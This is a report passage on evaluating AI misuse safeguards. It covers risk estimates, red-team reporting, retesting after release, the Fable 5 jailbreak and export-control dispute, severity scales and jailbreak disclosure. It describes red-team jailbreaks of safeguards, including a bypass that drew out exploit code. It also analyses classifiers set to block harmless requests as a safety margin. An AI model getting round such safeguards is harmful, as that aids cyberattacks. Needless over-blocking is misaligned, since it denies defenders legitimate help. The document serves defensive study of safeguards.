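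Developers can also restructure the argument. Barrett and colleagues suggest supporting a claim with several different lines of argument. If two independent arguments each have a 70% chance of being sound, there is a 91% chance that at least one is. Developers can also make a more modest claim. It is easier to defend the claim that the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 2% than the claim that a model poses no cyber risk.

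Barrett and colleagues also recommend asking outsiders to look for reasons each claim might be false, since developers tend to overlook flaws in their own systems. The researchers found the confidence figures hard to justify, but concluded that producing them improves the safety case.

### Whether the numbers give false precision

Critics of quantified risk estimates worry, with good reason, that a figure such as 1.0% a year looks like a measurement when it is mostly a chain of judgements. Righetti notes that experts have used similar models of nuclear terrorism and reached vastly different conclusions, and that many researchers recommend combining numbers with qualitative analysis when attacks are rare. A company could also adjust a few uncertain inputs until the result fell below its limit.

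People tend to repeat the central estimate without its range, which can be seriously misleading. Righetti's central estimate with AI is 14,000 deaths a year, and the 90% range runs from 1,200 to 305,000. The central estimate is a median, so half the simulated outcomes are higher, some of them far higher. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about four times the median, or nearly 60,000. Residual risk is an expected value, so the average is the figure to compare with a limit on expected deaths.

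The usual reply is that an unstated estimate, like an unstated risk tolerance, still exists but is harder to correct. If a developer calls its residual risk "low" because it privately assumes 200 attackers, someone who knows that the true figure is 2,000 can't see the mistake. SaferAI gives this reason for publishing its figures, which let experts find exactly where they disagree. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* also says that an uncertain model is more helpful than none, but warns readers to be careful when the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details.

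Some evidence supports the reply. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed forecasters the results of the laboratory trial and one another's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk converged. A group can agree on a wrong answer, but the forecasters could respond to the new evidence only because they had committed to figures beforehand.

The critics are right that an estimate of 0.9 against a limit of 1 is not enough reason to approve a model. Their case against using numbers at all is weaker, because a developer can still use rough numbers to find which input matters most. To do this, the developer varies each input across its plausible range and checks whether the decision changes. If the risk stays far below the limit even with the highest plausible number of attackers, better data on attackers would be a waste of money. The next trial should measure uplift if a modest change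 in it takes the risk over the limit.

### How the baseline changes the answer

Added risk also depends on what the developer compares its model with. In the earlier example, attackers had 0.040 expected successes a year with no AI and 0.097 with the guarded model, so the model added 0.057. If attackers already had 0.085 expected successes a year using an open-weight model from the internet, the guarded model would add only 0.012, almost 80% less.

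The lower figure fairly measures what this release changes today, but it becomes a problem when every company uses it. If five companies each release a model that adds 0.02 successes a year to whatever is already available, each can truthfully report a small added risk. Together, the five models add 0.10 a year, which is two and a half times the risk with no AI. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as a world without generative AI, would show that increase.

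Rival models also differ in how reliable they are as a baseline. Attackers will still have an open-weight model next year, but the company behind a closed model could improve its safeguards or withdraw it. If the model behind the 0.085 were closed and its owner withdrew it, the new model's added risk would immediately return to 0.057. A developer that uses a closed rival as a baseline should therefore keep checking that the rival is still available and still as easy to misuse.

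The risk a new model adds also depends on how soon open-weight models will match it. If they will do so in six months, the release brings the danger forward by half a year. At 0.057 extra successes a year, that adds about 0.03 successes in total, much less than a permanent increase would. But the release might also help open models catch up sooner, since researchers have already used a guarded model's answers to improve weaker open ones.

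Trials are harder to run when the comparison is with a rival model rather than with the internet alone. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether novices could better plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus with Beam, the company's new model, than with Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The results were not statistically significant, and one participant's result was a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material help to novices. That goes too far, because a trial this small could fail to detect a real uplift.

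By a rough calculation, if AI raised success on a planning task from 30% to 67%, researchers would need about 25 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 30% of a rival model's users succeeded and 40% of the new model's users did, they would need about 350 in each group for the same chance. A company that compares its model with a strong rival in a small trial will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if its model is more dangerous.

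Developers should report how much risk a model adds compared with both a fixed baseline and the best alternative attackers can get. They should name that alternative and show how much work it takes to misuse it, because a rival's model is a weaker substitute if getting past its safeguards takes three months.

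## Deciding on release and testing again afterwards

Even with an estimate of added risk, someone still has to decide whether to release the model as planned, restrict it, delay it or add safeguards. The developer normally makes that choice, although in June 2026 the US government overrode one developer's decision three days after a release. Testers can help most by reporting exactly what their tests support and leaving the rest to whoever decides.

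### What testers can report for each decision

| Decision | What testers can report | What their tests can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | The version they attacked, their hours and access, and whether the safeguards met the requirement | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Restrict access | Which topics, products or kinds of customer the safeguards cover badly | Whether approved customers will behave |
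| Delay | Which tests are unfinished, and which results could change the decision | Whether the extra evidence is worth the wait |
| Add safeguards | Which attacks worked, and whether the repaired version stops them and close variants | Whether someone will find a new kind of attack |

Suppose testers planned 400 hours of attacks and have done 200 by the launch date. They could report that none of ten attackers reached the 20 answers in the requirement, that half the hours remain, and that nobody has yet attacked the version that can use a computer. This would be much more useful than reporting only "no serious problems so far", because the developer could then launch the chat product and hold back the version that can use a computer.

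Developers can also restrict access by topic. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of vetted organisations, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone. When Fable's classifiers flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Testers therefore have to assess Opus 4.8 as well, because it may still help with flagged requests. Later that month, OpenAI initially gave its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

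### Why a test result expires

After release, far more people attack the safeguards than any red team could include, and anyone can copy a jailbreak that one of them publishes. Attackers also invent new methods. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its newest classifiers had withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak. In February, AISI introduced its automated attack on the best-defended systems. A test result from January was therefore out of date a month later, even if the developer had changed nothing.

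Developers often change safeguards soon after release. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic altered the model's safeguard against helping rivals build advanced AI, according to the change log of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also said at launch that it would refine its classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. A classifier that blocks fewer requests may also miss more harmful ones, so the launch tests could overstate how well the later version works.

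Testers can state when their result stops applying. For example, it might hold for three months, or until the developer changes a classifier, adds a product feature or learns of a universal jailbreak. The retest needn't repeat everything. After a classifier update, testers could rerun every old jailbreak and give a fresh team a few days with the new version. For a new feature, they need new attacks, because the old ones weren't designed to test it.

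### The one-month response

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* gives its hypothetical developer three policies:

- Test capabilities and safeguards before release, and release the model only if the estimated risk is below the limit.
- Keep testing the safeguards while the model is in use. Red-teamers may spend months on one idea, search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets.
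- If a test predicts that the risk will cross the limit, correct the problem within a month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

A one-month response time is short enough only if the risk rises slowly once the safeguards fail. The safety case checks this by simulating a deployment many times. Novices begin their attempts at random times, and at a chosen point a universal jailbreak makes all the safeguards useless. The risk then rises gradually, because attackers still need time to finish their work. With the example's settings, it takes three months to cross the limit, so a developer that acts within one month does so at least two months before that point.

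The simulation rests on three assumptions: after the failure, the model is as helpful as its pre-mitigation version; attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace; and the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, or when.

The three months also depend on how far below the limit the risk started. In the earlier example with ten attempts a year, attackers had 0.040 expected successes a year without AI. Suppose all the safeguards fail on one day, and each attempt succeeds or fails only when the attacker's time runs out.

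| Days since the safeguards failed | Expected successes per year at that point | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.097 | 0.057 |
| 30 | 0.180 | 0.140 |
| 90 | 0.277 | 0.237 |
| 180 | 0.330 | 0.290 |

A developer whose limit is 0.2 added successes a year would cross it after about 67 days, so a month would be enough time to respond. With a limit of 0.1 and the same safeguards, the developer would cross it after about 16 days, so a month would be too long. A developer that wants a month to respond has to release the model with its risk well below the limit.

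The developer also has to notice the failure. Those 67 days start when attackers get the jailbreak, which may be long before the developer hears of it. If the repair takes 30 days, the developer has about five weeks to discover the jailbreak.

For automated hacking and other harms that take only hours or days, a month is far too long whatever the limit, a point conceded in the safety case. A month may also be too long if a famous jailbreak attracts people who would never otherwise have tried. The simulation is based on the assumption that this doesn't happen. Even after a prompt response, attackers keep the answers they have already saved.

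Finally, the company must be willing to withdraw a product that earns money. The safety case uses the company's own policy as evidence of this. Practice would be better evidence, and the safety case recommends that developers rehearse their response before release.

### Claude Fable 5 before its release

The best-documented test of such a response began with Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic reported that an external public bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. This is weaker evidence about Fable than it sounds because, according to the system card, participants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts. Participants did find two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. A separate private bounty on Fable received 2,000 submissions, none of them successful, but participants had no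 programming access to the model, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks.

AISI had better access. It attacked the final launch version of Fable's safeguards against hacking, and within a few hours its red team had a jailbreak that got answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, the team could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack. It could not yet reliably get the model through a complete long attack, and was still working on this when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned that it had had little time and that these figures don't measure how robust the safeguards are.

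Anthropic had expected its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, so AISI's partial success in under three days was uncomfortably close to that limit. Narrow jailbreaks were unsurprising, because another outside team, Trajectory Labs, had already found a way to make Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, although adapting the method to the launch version took five days.

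Anthropic's automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks with Fable, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards. Fable's safeguards were probably a large improvement, but the most capable outside testers had not finished testing them.

What American officials had tested is much less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* lists the US government among those who spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before launch. The system card's account of how the hacking safeguards were tested includes findings from AISI and several private firms but attributes none to an American agency. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of those hours were the government's, or which version it attacked.

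### The export controls and the return

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as people logged in, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

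The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon and training a new classifier. On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a limited group. This group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

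Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. CyberScoop gives the figure as 99.9%, and the difference matters if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. At 0.1%, the chance would be about 10%. Anthropic adds that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Both figures are good evidence that the patch works, but they cover only one known technique, so they give little indication of how well the classifier would block a new one.

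Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they are extraordinarily strong. CAISI has published no findings, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* also attributes the praise to Anthropic. Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so its silence isn't evidence against the claim, but it also means outsiders can't check how long CAISI tested, what it attacked or whether it had reservations. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, the government's own testers disagreed with the case for the shutdown.

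Anthropic doesn't mention any AISI test of the new classifier. The only public check was FAR.AI's July test, which used fairly simple attacks. None of them was a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic considers it minor. In the company's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

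The comparison with weaker models is strong evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report added little risk. It is less informative about the risk from the bypass itself, because someone who gets past a safeguard may happen to ask for something that weaker models can also do. To measure that risk, testers would have to try the bypass on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic states that the bypass exposed no abilities specific to models that strong, but it describes no test of this kind.

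Under Anthropic's own rules, Fable's classifiers apparently should have blocked the demonstration, however harmless it was in this case. In July the company published a list of what the classifiers should and should not block, and developing exploits is among the things to block. It rates finding flaws that other models can also find as low-risk and expects to allow many such requests, so most of what the Amazon researchers got was acceptable.

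The government has explained its decisions in much less detail. According to CNAS, the administration described the finding as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner" and issued the order when Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access. Bove reports that officials feared hostile actors could jailbreak the model, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. None of these statements includes a technical standard that Fable failed in June and met in July.

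Still, it was reasonable for officials to act quickly given what they knew. They had a credible report that someone had got past the safeguards on one of the world's best hacking models, and a serious bypass could have done damage within days. Waiting a month would have been a mistake. Their choice of remedy is harder to defend. During the investigation, Anthropic could have kept the model available for other work and reduced the danger by sending many more coding and security requests to Opus 4.8.

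Outside specialists mostly sided with Anthropic. Anthropic showed the findings to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, and she wrote "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She thought the prompts drew out abilities that defenders need, and she told CyberScoop that the export restrictions were "heavy handed". Techzine also called the bypass minor at most in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admitted it knew few of the specifics.

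CNAS was more cautious and described the severity as contested. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process for reproducing each reported jailbreak, testing it on other companies' models and rating the risk. The response would depend on the rating, ranging from a patch to identity checks on users to cutting off public access. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that export restrictions on AI models may sometimes be justified, also asked for a transparent process with consistent standards.

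The most worrying criticism for future testing comes from Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Ma quotes him suggesting that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government. Pre-release testing in the United States is voluntary for companies, so the government could lose evidence it needs if it punishes them for being candid. Chatham House makes a similar point about allies, since restrictions on foreign access also shut out foreign safety institutes.

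Anthropic promised designated government partners earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, as well as staff to work alongside the evaluators. It also promised to let these partners independently test any new safeguards it builds after a significant jailbreak. Keeping these promises would fill a gap in the executive order, which provides only for testing capabilities.

### The cost of blocking too much

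Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards interrupted fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. When a request is flagged, users see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8, so a mistake affects them less than a refusal would.

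In cybersecurity, wrongly blocked requests can also increase risk. A defender who can't get help finding a flaw may leave it for an attacker to find. If a stricter classifier prevents one break-in a year but stops defenders from fixing flaws that lead to two, it increases the total number of break-ins. Testers who check a safeguard patch should therefore run the same ordinary coding and security tasks before and after it, and publish both rates of wrongly blocked requests next to the share of attacks the patch stops.

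### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

Part of the problem in June was the lack of an agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. The draft scale described earlier, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, is an attempt to provide one. Anthropic has been developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its levels are 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). The table shows the criteria for low and high scores on each of the four axes.

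| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools do the same job | The output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

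Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to find a famous old flaw in a common program, one that every free scanner also finds. The jailbreak is public and works the first time, so it would score high for ease and discoverability. But the capability gain is zero, so under the draft rules scoring ends there and the jailbreak is rated level 0.

Suppose someone had used the same jailbreak before anybody knew about the flaw. The capability gain would be high, because no other tool could have found the flaw. Breadth would still be zero, since the technique works on only one flaw, and the other two scores would not change. The overall rating would be higher, and reviewers could raise it further because an unknown flaw in widely used software is dangerous in itself. Anthropic gives a similar example using Log4Shell, a real flaw from December 2021. The model does the same thing in both years, but its rating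 is lower in the later year because other tools can do it too by then.

Anthropic says weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, so the bypass would probably score zero for capability gain and get the lowest rating. That rating may well be right, but it also suits Anthropic, which drafted the scale after the dispute. Techzine criticised Anthropic for trying to write the rules for the whole industry.

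The scale measures how much risk a jailbreak adds to a changing baseline. A jailbreak that helps with serious attacks rates as level 0 if a poorly guarded rival model already gives the same help, so a government may also want to know the total risk.

CNAS proposes four axes, one of which, depth, has no direct equivalent in Anthropic's draft. Depth describes whether a jailbreak works for a single question, for a longer conversation or for long autonomous tasks. In AISI's test of Fable, for example, the red team needed hours to get single answers, but after two more days it still couldn't reliably get a complete attack. Without the depth axis, those two results could get nearly the same rating.

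The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, has since published version 1.0 of a similar Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores four components from 0 to 3, two for severity and two for likelihood. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should stop a powerful jailbreak from getting a low rating just because it was hard to find. The framework still has a moving baseline. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

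### Bounties, disclosure and incidents as evidence

Amazon could take its findings to the government, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that an independent researcher who finds a jailbreak may have nowhere to report it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and so has both expertise in outside testing and a stake in there being more of it.

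They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, both companies run bounties that researchers must apply to join. Participants sign agreements not to publish their findings without permission, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Since the Fable dispute, Anthropic has also run an open channel for jailbreaks related to hacking. It doesn't pay, but anyone can use it without signing such an agreement. They can also warn other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing.

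Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A company with no working channel may receive few serious reports even if its safeguards are weak, so a lack of reports is evidence of safety only if people had a way to send them and a reason to look for flaws.

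Even with a good reporting channel, the number of valid reports is easy to misread. Suppose one company gets 40 valid reports from 1,000 participants, and another gets 20 from 100. The second company received fewer reports, but its participants were five times as likely to find something. Companies should therefore publish the number of participants and the hours they spent along with the number of jailbreaks.

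The time each repair took may be even more useful, because patching speed greatly affects residual risk. If a developer assumed before release that it would block each jailbreak within three days, it can check that assumption against its record and correct the risk estimate without waiting for anyone to cause harm.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to collect such figures. It would accept reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected company and the relevant governments, and publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long repairs take. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that submits reports about AI models through CERT/CC's process.

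Sharing reports would also reduce the problem of developers grading reports about their own products, which they have an obvious reason to do leniently. But AI companies would have to cooperate, and some may not want a written record of known dangers that a plaintiff could later use in court. Nobody could rely on sharing unless the law required it, or governments and large customers made it a condition of buying AI.

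Unlike bounties, incidents of real misuse provide evidence about attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These cases show that some attackers will make the effort, so an estimate that assumes nobody will is wrong. How many others tried is unknown, because a company sees only the misuse that its monitoring catches or someone reports.

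Stored records can reveal some of what the monitoring missed. Anthropic now keeps all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate new jailbreaks. When someone reports a jailbreak, staff can search the records for other users who had already found it and estimate how long it was in circulation. If attackers had been using it for 45 days, the records of the first 15 would have been deleted. The developer should therefore assume that attackers had the jailbreak before the earliest use it can find.
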